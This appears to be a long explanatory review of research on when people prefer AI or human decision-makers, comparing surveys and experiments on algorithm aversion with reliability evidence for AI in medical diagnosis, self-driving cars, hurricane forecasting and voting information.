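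The preference for AI was also stronger for physical robots than for algorithms, and in studies that measured attitudes rather than behaviour. It was stronger when different people judged the AI and the human than when the same people judged both, and in countries with low unemployment. The preference for humans was stronger in countries with more education and internet use. Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, suggested to MIT that people who fear being replaced are less likely to embrace AI. His explanation is plausible, but a comparison between countries cannot show that the people who fear being replaced are the ones who resist AI.

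Checks for publication bias gave mixed results. For tasks where AI was rated less capable and personalization more necessary, published studies reported a stronger preference for humans than unpublished studies did. For tasks where both ratings were high, published studies reported a weaker preference for humans than unpublished ones.

### Whether the explanation is circular

Saying that people prefer AI where they think it is better explains little if the preference and the belief are the same thing. The explanation would be circular if the researchers had inferred a task's capability rating from the preferences they wanted to explain. Ratings by outsiders avoid this problem. To test two rival descriptions of a task, Qin and colleagues had thirteen outside coders read the 93 decision contexts in the meta-analysis and rate, from 1 to 6, how much each involved logical reasoning and how much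 it involved emotions.

The two rival explanations, objectivity and emotion, did not work as well. People slightly preferred humans (−0.20) even for tasks that called for a lot of reasoning and little personalization, which should have favoured AI if reasoning were what mattered. This counts against objectivity as a general explanation, although logical reasoning and objectivity are not quite the same. Emotion added little once capability was taken into account. Where people saw the AI as more capable, the average was 0.07 for less emotional tasks and 0.18 for more emotional ones, and neither differed clearly from zero. Where they saw it as less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50.

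Capability therefore explains much of people's willingness to hand a task to an AI, but it is also the dimension most at risk of circularity. Asking people whether an AI is better than a human at diagnosis is very close to asking whether they would rather have the AI, and someone who dislikes the idea of a machine doctor may answer no to both. Outside raters do not remove this problem, because they share the attitudes of their society. The need for personalization has a similar weakness, because people may call a task personal partly to explain why a human should do it.

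A stronger test would give some people accuracy figures to change their beliefs about capability, then record people's choices. Castelo and colleagues' stock index experiment similarly changed beliefs about objectivity, so it supports a causal claim better than the meta-analysis can, though it covers only one task.

Perceived capability is also different from reliability. The framework predicts that people will accept a poor AI if they think it is good and the task seems impersonal, and will reject an excellent one if they think it is bad. None of the articles listed in the meta-analysis's supplement is later than 2022, so their participants were judging AI by the systems of that time or earlier. If people now think AI is more capable, the framework predicts that they will accept it for more impersonal tasks but still prefer humans for tasks they consider personal.

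### A small and shrinking reluctance

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 effects from 136 studies covering more than 119,000 people. They measured acceptance of AI as a substitute for a human, including attitudes, intentions and actual use. They found that people were, on average, slightly reluctant to accept AI, and that this reluctance was decreasing.

This is compatible with what Qin and colleagues found, because an average over all tasks would be slightly negative if people liked AI for some tasks and disliked it for more. Li and colleagues also found that acceptance depends on an AI's capability, its role, the scope of its expertise and how human-like it seems.

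The decrease is less certain. Qin and colleagues tested whether results varied with publication year, but their abstract doesn't list year among the influences. A trend across studies also doesn't follow the same people over time. It could appear because researchers moved on to tasks for which people had always been willing to use AI, or because the AI they described to participants improved.

Young US adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health, according to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026).

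### Comparing the experiments with polls

Polls ask the same people about many tasks, so they offer a rough check on the experiments. In March 2026, CBS News (2026) and the polling company YouGov asked 2,500 US adults what they would be comfortable having AI do. People tended to be comfortable with impersonal or boring tasks, such as proofreading and searching online. They were less comfortable with AI making medical diagnoses, doing their taxes, handling their finances or driving their taxis. Answers differed only slightly by age.

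People's discomfort with AI doing their taxes doesn't fit well with the view that they trust AI with objective tasks, since a tax return mostly applies written rules to recorded sums. High stakes explain the discomfort better. Personalization could too, if people think of their finances as unusual, but that explanation can be adjusted to fit any result after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to predict beforehand which tasks people will call personal.

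Driving a taxi is hardly personal, but people doubt AI's ability to do it. In another YouGov survey, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, people predicted how AI would compare with professionals in ten years. For driving, 22% expected AI to be better and 43% expected it to be worse, compared with 57% and 11% for translation.

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, Yam and colleagues found that translation was also the healthcare task for which the largest share of people accepted AI. Diagnosis fits this pattern less well. In the YouGov survey, 31% expected AI to be better than professionals at diagnosis and 28% expected it to be worse. But Yam and colleagues found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing healthcare tasks such as diagnoses and treatments, while 30% were comfortable. The two surveys covered different people and different times, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that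 doubts about AI's ability don't fully explain the discomfort.

Among healthcare tasks, deciding insurance claims had the smallest share of people who accepted AI. This task, too, largely involves applying written terms to a case. People may suspect that an insurer's AI would serve the insurer, which would make it a bad choice of judge even if it were highly accurate. Neither perceived capability nor personalization covers that worry.

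Many people want AI to do part of a task. In a Quinnipiac University poll described in eWeek's *Most Americans Now Say AI Will Do More Harm Than Good*, 81% of respondents preferred a combination of AI and a human for reading medical scans, even if AI were proven more accurate than a human, and 3% would rely on AI alone. An experiment that offered only a choice between AI and a human could misrepresent the 81%, who would reject an unsupervised AI but accept one that a doctor checks.

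People's use of AI follows a similar order. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information, 13% to get news, and 4% for companionship. However, low use doesn't necessarily mean resistance, since many people may not be looking for a companion of any kind.

Some people seem to be more wary of AI whatever it is doing, so the tasks don't explain all of the variation. In the CBS News poll, people who would not want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military using AI to analyse data.

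The table rates the evidence for each feature mainly by whether researchers changed the feature itself or only compared tasks that differ in it.

| Feature of the task | Effect on willingness to use AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Seems objective | Increases it | Moderate. Changing only the description of a task changed reliance, but a similar rating did not predict preferences across the meta-analysis. |
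| Is difficult for the person | Increases it slightly | Moderate for counting people in photographs and weak elsewhere, because earlier studies disagree. |
| Has an unpredictable outcome | Reduces it | Moderate. Nine studies support it, all from one pair of researchers. |
| Has high stakes | Reduces it | Weak. Most of the evidence compares tasks that also differ in other ways. |
| AI seems more capable than people | Increases it | Strong as an association. The belief may partly reflect the preference. |
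| Seems to need personalization | Reduces it if the AI seems capable | Moderate. It rests on comparisons between tasks and has no clear effect where the AI seems less capable. |

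## Whether reluctance is a belief about accuracy or an objection to machines deciding

A patient may refuse an AI diagnosis because they believe the AI is more likely than a doctor to be wrong. The AI's record on similar patients can show whether that belief is true. But a patient may also accept that the AI is more accurate and still want a doctor to decide, and no record of results can show that this preference is mistaken. People want other things from a decision too, such as someone who is accountable for it, and they may reasonably give up some accuracy to get them.

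Choosing a doctor who is less accurate than the AI means accepting more errors. Patients can make that choice for their own diagnoses, but a manager who makes it for thousands of other people needs a better reason than personal unease.

### Separating belief from dislike

Antoniou puts the distinction into a model of someone who evaluates work by humans and algorithms. The evaluator has a prior belief about how good each group usually is, sees some evidence about the particular piece of work, and may also simply dislike using work from one of the groups. In simplified form:

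aversion = w × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + (dislike of algorithms' work − dislike of humans' work)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluator relies on the prior belief instead of the evidence. It shrinks as the evidence becomes more precise.

Suppose someone thinks that economists' answers deserve 70 points on average and chatbots' answers 60, and dislikes using a chatbot's answer as much as losing 2 points of quality. If the prior belief and the evidence count equally, the weight on the belief, w, is 0.5 and the aversion is 0.5 × 10 + 2, or 7 points. If the evidence is nine times as precise as the belief, w falls to 0.1 and the aversion to 3 points. With perfect evidence, only the 2 points of dislike remain. This suggests testing for dislike by measuring how much reluctance remains when accuracy is known to be equal.

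Antoniou's own experiment, in which people did not favour human answers to economic questions, is a weak version of this test. In March 2025, 349 people in the UK each judged whether five answers were correct and earned £0.50 for every judgment they got right. Antoniou scored each person by subtracting the number of answers they marked wrong from the number they marked right. On subjective questions, the score was 0.26 higher when the answers were labelled as coming from economists than when they were labelled as coming from chatbots. On objective questions, it was 0.12 lower with the economist label. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

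Antoniou calculated that the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate difference on the subjective questions. The experiment also depended on people finding the subjective answers harder to judge and so relying more on their beliefs about the source, but participants judged 1.18 more answers correctly on the subjective questions than on the objective ones.

The task also gave people little reason to show dislike. They gave the chatbot no power over anyone by marking its answer as correct, and they lost money if they marked a good answer as wrong. Antoniou suggests that aversion may matter more when people hand over a decision and could later regret the result.

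### Choosing between equally accurate deciders

In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch studied how people choose between a human and an algorithm for decisions that affect them. They asked 3,971 people in the US to imagine a decision about whether they would get a bank loan, join a clinical trial, pay a traffic fine or win a coffee shop gift card. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the error rate, cost and speed of both, and let the person switch.

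When cost and speed were equal, 65% chose the human if both error rates were unknown, 60% if both were low, and 64% if both were high. Some people who didn't know the error rates may have guessed that the algorithm would make more mistakes. But the preference was nearly as common when the rates were known to be equal, which suggests that most of it was not a belief about accuracy. Bambauer and Risch also report a nearly even split at equal error rates, but that result includes versions of the survey in which the algorithm was cheaper or faster.

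Lower cost or greater speed easily outweighed the preference. When both error rates were unknown but the algorithm was cheaper or faster, 65% chose the algorithm. Some people accepted more errors for a better price. When the algorithm had a high error rate and the human a low one, 17% chose the algorithm at equal cost, and 34% chose it when it offered better terms, such as a fine of $200 instead of $300. Speed mattered less than cost. Across all versions, making the algorithm faster raised the share who chose it from 48% to 57%, while making it cheaper or more generous raised the share from 43% to 61%.

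People also tended to keep whichever decider the survey assigned them, so few seem to have firmly objected to algorithms making these decisions. But the choices were hypothetical, and the survey left out criminal sentencing and other serious decisions, where firm objections are more likely.

Schaap and colleagues varied both how good the results would be and who made the final decision. Besides the imagined investment, they ran an experiment in which people invested a real £1 and another in which people imagined a human expert or an algorithm choosing someone for them to date. The table shows how far people moved towards the algorithm, on a scale from 1 to 7, when its results would be better or when they could make the final decision themselves.

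| Experiment | Shift when the algorithm offered better results | Shift when the algorithm left people the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined investment | 2.4 (21% profit instead of 3%) | 0.5 |
| Real £1 investment | 2.0 (21% profit instead of 3%) | No clear effect |
| Imagined date | 1.3 (95% accuracy instead of 75%) | 1.7 |

In the dating experiment, having the final say mattered more to people than a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy. In the real investment it had no detectable effect, perhaps because few people care who controls a sum as small as a pound. People also wanted the final say over the human matchmaker, so a wish for control is not necessarily an objection to machines. They clearly preferred the algorithm when only the algorithm left them the final say (an average answer of 5.55), and modestly preferred the human when both offered the same control (about 3.1).

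### Patients who think they are exceptions

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were less likely to use healthcare from an AI than from a human and would pay less for it. People were also less sensitive to differences in performance when the provider was an AI. The researchers attribute this to uniqueness neglect, a concern that an AI will consider a patient's own characteristics and circumstances less than a human would. This concern resembles the need for personalization that Qin and colleagues found across many tasks, but here people are worried about themselves.

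Longoni and colleagues found stronger resistance to medical AI among people who considered themselves more unique. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was someone else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision.

This reluctance looks mostly like a belief about accuracy in one's own case. A patient can accept that an AI and a doctor are each right 90% of the time and still expect the AI to do worse for them. A moral objection to machines treating patients would presumably apply to other patients too, but the concern disappeared when the patient was somebody else.

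The belief may be correct for someone whose combination of illnesses is rare in the AI's training data, but it can't be correct for everyone, because the AI's average accuracy already includes unusual patients. Grove and Meehl's review showed that knowing more about a patient doesn't guarantee a better judgment.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) read Longoni and colleagues as claiming that people always prefer a human provider. They reanalysed the data and showed that this was true only when the human and the AI had performed equally well. When people knew that the AI had performed better, they clearly preferred the AI. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision process* that they had claimed resistance only when all else was equal. "Compensatory" means that a strength can make up for a weakness elsewhere.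 Pezzo and Beckstead welcomed the clarification but warned that other researchers cite such work as if accuracy could not make up for the resistance.

So the two sides agree on the main point. Patients prefer a human at equal accuracy, and a better record can change their minds.

### Moral decisions

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, looked for an objection to machines deciding that would remain even if the machines performed well. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for a human or a machine to make particular decisions. For life-and-death decisions on the road, a human driver averaged 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole, a committee averaged 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

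Doubts about the machines' accuracy could explain these ratings, so Bigman and Gray next told people how each decision had turned out. In one story, a child hit by a car will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A doctor or a computer decides to operate, and the child dies. The average rating was 2.81 for the doctor and 1.91 for the computer. In another story, a missile misses a terrorist and kills four children. The average rating was 2.97 when an officer ordered the strike and 1.69 when a computer did. People also preferred humans in experiments where the decisions turned out well.

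Even when both deciders have the same outcome, people could still think the doctor would decide more accurately over 100 such cases. Operating would kill one patient in 20 even if it were always the right choice, so a single death is very weak evidence of who decides better.

Bigman and Gray tested the effect of performance more directly in their final experiment by making the machine seem more expert. This reduced the aversion, but only when they made the machine's advantage over the human especially obvious. Limiting the machine to giving advice also reduced the aversion. Competence can therefore outweigh at least part of the objection, though people may need to be shown the comparison plainly.

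The researchers attribute this reluctance to a belief that moral decisions require a mind that can both think and feel. Participants rated the parole computer well below the committee on thinking and planning, and gave it 1.20 out of 5 on feeling, compared with 3.70 for the committee. If people object because they think the computer can't feel, making it more accurate will not satisfy them.

The evidence for this is mixed. In a statistical analysis of the parole experiment, ratings of the ability to feel accounted for about a tenth of the gap in acceptability, while ratings of the ability to think accounted for about half. In the missile experiment, ratings of feeling accounted for two-thirds of the gap, but participants had just read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion". In a later experiment, making the machine seem more able to feel did not make people more willing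 to let it decide. The thinking scale also included intelligence and foresight, so the perceived lack of mind that Bigman and Gray describe may partly be a belief about competence.

### Responsibility, a hearing, control and dignity

In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Cass Sunstein and Jared Gaffe list the reasons people resist algorithms. Some are beliefs about accuracy. Experienced IT workers, for example, rejected an algorithm's advice when they foresaw harm to other systems that the algorithm did not account for. Other reasons would remain even if everyone knew the algorithm was accurate.

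People may be reluctant to let an algorithm decide because they want control, whether they value choosing for its own sake or want to learn from their mistakes. Someone may enjoy planning a holiday, and a retiree may pick their own investments even though they expect a lower return. Sunstein and Gaffe write that such people "prefer to be subjects rather than objects." They add that this applies when people would otherwise rely on their own judgment. It doesn't explain why a patient would rather have a doctor decide than an AI, since the patient gives up control in both cases.

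People may be reluctant to let machines decide because they want someone to be responsible. A doctor can explain a fatal decision, apologise for it and lose a licence over it. Software can do none of this in a way that most people would accept. But a hospital can answer for the software it uses, so wanting someone to be responsible is as good a reason to make legal liability clear as to have a human decide. Responsibility can also make algorithms more attractive, because an employee may follow one to have something to blame.

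People facing a penalty may also want a hearing, where they can explain themselves to someone who can understand and reconsider. In Bambauer and Risch's survey, 44% of people chose the algorithm for a traffic fine, the lowest share for any decision, compared with 58% for a bank loan. Bambauer and Risch think people prefer humans more as the stakes rise. But a loan usually matters more than a fine, and in their pilot study people showed no clear difference in preference between a criminal charge and a traffic offence. Being accused may affect people's preference more than the stakes do. The survey can't confirm that people wanted a hearing, because the human judge in the traffic story only reviewed documents, as the algorithm did.

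People who want a hearing may be objecting partly to the procedure. Bambauer and Risch cite work by Chen and colleagues in which changes to the process closed the gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic judges. A court that uses an algorithm could still let people speak and appeal to a person.

Objections based on dignity are harder to meet this way. Some people feel that only another human should decide whether a person goes to prison or receives asylum. The legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment on grounds of democratic equality, the idea that citizens should answer to other citizens. This is a serious reason, but it is weaker if the human judge spends two minutes on the file and approves whatever the software recommends.

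Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that strong data on performance could overcome moral qualms. They worry that resistance may be greatest in the decisions where better accuracy would prevent the most deaths or wrongful detentions. Performance data may well persuade someone whose qualm is a quick emotional reaction, but someone who believes that a defendant is owed a human judge could consistently accept the data and still object.

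### Using the test, and where it fails

A clinic can run the test on its own patients by describing a doctor and an AI that are each right in 90 of 100 cases like the patient's, with the same cost, waiting time and right to a second opinion. If a patient prefers the doctor, the stated accuracy does not explain the preference. The clinic can then raise the AI's figure until the patient switches. A patient who stays with the doctor at 93 but switches at 94 would accept three extra errors per 100 cases to have a human decide, but not four. A patient who would not switch even at 100 has an objection that accuracy cannot outweigh.

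The test fails when people do not believe the figures, and researchers often check only whether participants have read them. In Schaap and colleagues' first experiment, 98% of participants correctly recalled the profit that the algorithm offered, but people can remember a figure and still doubt it. *In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found that learning something about algorithms left many people's preferences unchanged. Those people may have objected to algorithms or distrusted the information.

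The clinic should therefore also ask how many of 100 cases the patient actually expects the doctor and the AI each to get right, and then how likely each is to be right about the patient's own case. If patients give the AI lower numbers, the test does not show whether they object to machines deciding, because they do not believe the two are equally accurate. But a stated doubt about accuracy can itself come from an objection. Sunstein and Gaffe point out that skilled workers may refuse to recognise an algorithm's superiority because it is unpleasant to admit.

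The doctor and the AI can also have the same error rate but make different kinds of mistakes. If the doctor's ten mistakes are mostly needless referrals and the AI's are mostly missed cancers, a patient who prefers the doctor is still judging performance. The clinic has to match the kinds of mistakes as well as their number.

Some moral decisions have no agreed right answer, so the accuracy of humans and machines can't be held equal. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies by Myers and Everett with 2,604 participants. The participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning readier to judge an action by the total good it does, and they distrusted advisers who reasoned this way. A person who rejects such advice may be objecting to the moral theory behind it, and might reject the same advice from a human.

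## Trust set beside reliability in medicine, driving, weather and voting information

To tell whether a doubt about an AI's accuracy is mistaken, researchers have to measure how reliable the AI is on the same task. They have published figures on both people's attitudes and AI's performance in medicine, driving, weather forecasting and voting information. The two sets of figures seldom describe exactly the same product or task, so it takes judgment to decide which can be compared.

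### Measuring reliability

The people who would otherwise do the task should take the same test as the AI, under their normal working conditions. Doctors can look up rare diseases at work, so testing them without that option makes the AI's advantage look larger than it is.

The AI and the person should also be tested on the same cases. Suppose a clinic tests its mole-sorting software and its dermatologist on the same 200 photographs. The software sorts 180 correctly and the dermatologist 170. Both are right on 160, so the software alone is right on 20 and the dermatologist alone on 10. Their scores differ only because of those 30 photographs. If the two were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 about one time in ten, so the clinic has only weak evidence that the software is better. If each had sorted different photographs, the clinic could not compare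 them photograph by photograph, and it would not know which had the easier set.

The software's 180 correct answers are also only a sample of what it would do over thousands of patients. The usual margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. For 180 out of 200, the result is 90%, give or take 4 percentage points. A range calculated this way includes the true rate about 95% of the time. Eighteen out of 20 is also 90%, but the margin is 13 points. Halving a margin takes four times as many cases, so the clinic would need 800 photographs to get from 4 points to 2. Even if the software made no mistakes on 200 photographs, its true error rate could be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by 200).

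This formula accounts only for chance in which cases were tested, not for the possibility that the test photographs were sharper than those the clinic's camera takes, or that some answers the testers treated as correct were wrong.

### Repeating the question

AI models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and asking each question only once cannot show how much they vary. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change the names, the order or the layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

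On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that measure.

For each question, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers picked from the six would all be correct, then multiplied the chances for the four questions. The chance for a question is 1 if all six answers were correct, but only a third if five were, because 5 of the 15 possible sets of four leave out the wrong one. A model that made one mistake in a family's 24 answers would score 96% on a single try and 33% on consistency.

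If mistakes fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Averaged over all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right on only some tries. Small differences in accuracy still led to large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right.

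Single-try accuracy is the relevant figure for someone who asks one question once. The consistency figure is more relevant to a business that needs a long series of correct answers, or to a person who tries an AI on one question and assumes that it can handle similar ones. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four questions, so a user who saw correct answers to the other three would have had no warning.

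The drop to 86% doesn't mean that people are more reliable, because nobody tested whether one person could answer four variants four times each without a mistake. Four people answered each original question, and 90.8% of their answers were right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, which raised the human score, and that some model had failed during development, which lowered the models' scores. The exam is still good evidence that consistency lags behind accuracy, but it cannot show how often AI fails on easy questions in general.

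People and models also found different questions hard. On the original questions, before the researchers removed those that people often missed, people correctly answered 84% of those about images and 76% of those about mathematics and following procedures. On the final set, the models averaged 83% on images and 98% on mathematics. About 73% of the models' errors were in visual perception. A model's accuracy in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well it will read a scan.

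A product's settings can matter as much as its model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% on consistency at low reasoning effort, which is faster and uses less computing, and 67.6% at the highest effort. A buyer who read the higher figure and then chose the faster setting would get about half the consistency they expected.

### Medicine

Most Americans who ask chatbots about their health find the answers at least somewhat helpful. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of US adults use chatbots for health. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Of those who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful, and 5% of little or no help.

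Information can be helpful without being accurate, and some users seem to recognise this. An earlier Pew report, from April 2026, found that people who get health information from chatbots were more likely to call it convenient than accurate. The August figures also leave out people who tried a chatbot, found it useless and stopped, so they probably overstate how satisfied people would be if everyone used one.

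People are warier of AI for medical diagnosis. Yam and colleagues found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI doing tasks such as diagnosis, and only 31% in the YouGov survey expected it to diagnose better than professionals in ten years. But in two studies published in *Science* in 2026, AI already diagnosed more accurately than the doctors it was compared with.

One of them tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that simulates a panel of doctors discussing a case. It starts with limited information, chooses what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as the results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors reached it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references,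 and in 22% when they could not. The AI's 47-point lead over doctors with references is the fairer comparison, because doctors at work can look things up.

With 304 cases, the margin of error on the 83% is about 4 points, so luck cannot explain a lead of that size. The choice of cases and doctors explains some of it. Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, describes the cases as highly unusual and the doctors as general physicians. General physicians would normally refer such patients to a specialist, but no specialist teams took part. The system's lead was smaller, at 33 points, on a separate set of more typical emergency cases, where it scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

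The cases were also simulated, and the system got an answer whenever it asked a question. Real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and leave before their test results arrive. Lapid reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will next test the system on patients in emergency waiting rooms.

The other study, by researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School, included records of patients the emergency department had treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the team graded the AI's diagnoses at three points between a patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. An OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). This part of the study covered 76 cases, so each figure has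 a margin of error of about 11 points. A 12-point lead on so few cases is much weaker evidence than Microsoft's lead of 33 or 47 points, although the cases are more realistic. Hospital staff had already examined the patients and written down what mattered.

Someone using a chatbot at home has no such help. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked which conditions might be responsible and which of five actions to take, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

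| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The AI models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without an assigned model had odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high as people with one, and were about equally good at choosing what to do. The models' accuracy on their own was therefore a very poor guide to how well people would do with them.

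Information was lost both from users to models and from models to users. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when given the full scenario, and users often left that condition out of their answers. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested about two conditions per conversation and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

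The models in this trial were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are well behind today's best. Newer models may be better at asking for what a patient has left out, but higher scores on medical questions do not establish this. When Bean and colleagues gave the models exam questions on the same conditions, a model sometimes scored above 80% where people using it had scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients did not reproduce the failures either. Only another trial with real users can show how much of the gap remains with newer models.

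Deciding how urgently to seek care is the most dangerous part of the task, and many people use AI for it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The paper also cites a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could safely manage at home.

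Those error rates depend partly on the form of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the failures in five other models, which were given 17 scenarios first in the style of an exam and then as messages a patient might write. The models' overall results differed by about 6 points between the formats. That difference is too small to account for errors in half of all emergencies, and it was measured on different models. But because the format affects the results, 51.6% is not a reliable estimate of the share of real emergencies that the product would miss.

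People therefore seem to trust AI for the wrong medical tasks. They are comfortable asking a chatbot about their own symptoms, where the evidence that it helps is weak, but uncomfortable with AI diagnosing from a well-prepared case, where it has outperformed doctors. Patients who consider themselves unusual may have another reason to be uncomfortable with AI diagnosis, but that reason also applies to the chatbot.

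### Driving

In a 2025 survey by AAA, the motoring organisation, 13% of US drivers said they would trust riding in a self-driving car and 61% said they would be afraid to ride in one.

Waymo, which runs taxis without drivers in several US cities, has the best performance record. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compared the crashes of these cars with those of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

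The researchers worked for Waymo, but they published the comparison in a peer-reviewed journal, and US regulators require companies to report crashes of this kind. A harder problem is that the cars and the human drivers did not face the same situations, so the researchers had to compare crash rates per mile and adjust for where the cars drove. Human crash rates also come largely from police reports, which miss many minor collisions, so the comparison is more trustworthy for serious crashes than for minor ones.

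The figures describe an average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone, so Waymo's advantage over a sober, careful driver would be smaller than 85%. For a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi, the relevant comparison is with taxi drivers.

Even 56.7 million miles is too few to compare deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average fewer than one death over that distance. A car company could therefore have an excellent record on injuries and still lack the evidence to claim its cars kill fewer people.

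The distrust may not be a mistake. AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and Waymo's record doesn't show how safe other companies' cars are, or how safe its own would be on roads they have never driven. A driver in a snowy town can distrust self-driving cars without contradicting the study. Many people are also afraid of flying but know that it is safe, so fear of self-driving cars doesn't necessarily mean that people think they are unsafe.

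The YouGov survey is more informative because respondents predicted how well AI would perform. Of those surveyed, 43% expected AI to drive worse than professionals even in ten years. If they had Waymo's service in mind, they were probably too pessimistic, although professional drivers may crash less often than the average driver Waymo was compared with.

### Weather

Hurricane forecasting comes closer to a fair test of AI than medicine, driving or voting information does, because AI and human forecasters predict the same storms at the same time, and within days everyone can see where each storm went.

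The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP (2026), in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, reports that Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. This could give a town about an extra day to prepare. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season through 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about as accurately.

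The center's forecasters can see the AI's prediction before they issue their own, so the comparison is between the AI alone and experts who have it as one of their tools. The experts' changes to the AI's forecast made predictions of storm paths less accurate on average and made little difference to predictions of storm strength.

That is evidence of under-reliance, but it covers only part of one season. Forecasters issue a new forecast for a storm every few hours, and if the AI misjudges the winds steering the storm, it may repeat the mistake in all of them. A hundred forecasts of five storms therefore contain much less information than forecasts of a hundred storms. The 30% figure is also the largest advantage, not the average. Forecasters also have reasons to depart from the best model. One is to avoid sudden jumps between forecasts, because residents told to evacuate, then stay, then evacuate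 again in one day may stop listening.

The center ranks DeepMind's model among its best tools, so its forecasters do not seem averse to AI. Their trust appears to match the model's track record fairly closely, though it may be slightly too low for storm-path forecasts.

The public's trust is harder to judge. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, about three-quarters of US adults said AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather. That makes weather forecasting one of the more acceptable uses of AI, but people can support a small role for a model they consider mediocre. Most people also get their forecasts from a meteorologist or an app and may not know whether AI contributed. Whether they follow an evacuation warning depends on their trust in the source that issues it.

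### Voting information

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue (AP-NORC, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, 14% of their answers about voting logistics in October were wrong or outdated (NPR, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*).

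The chatbots' accuracy on voting questions averaged 86% but varied widely between products. About one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. A voter who knew only the average would expect too much from some of these products and too little from others.

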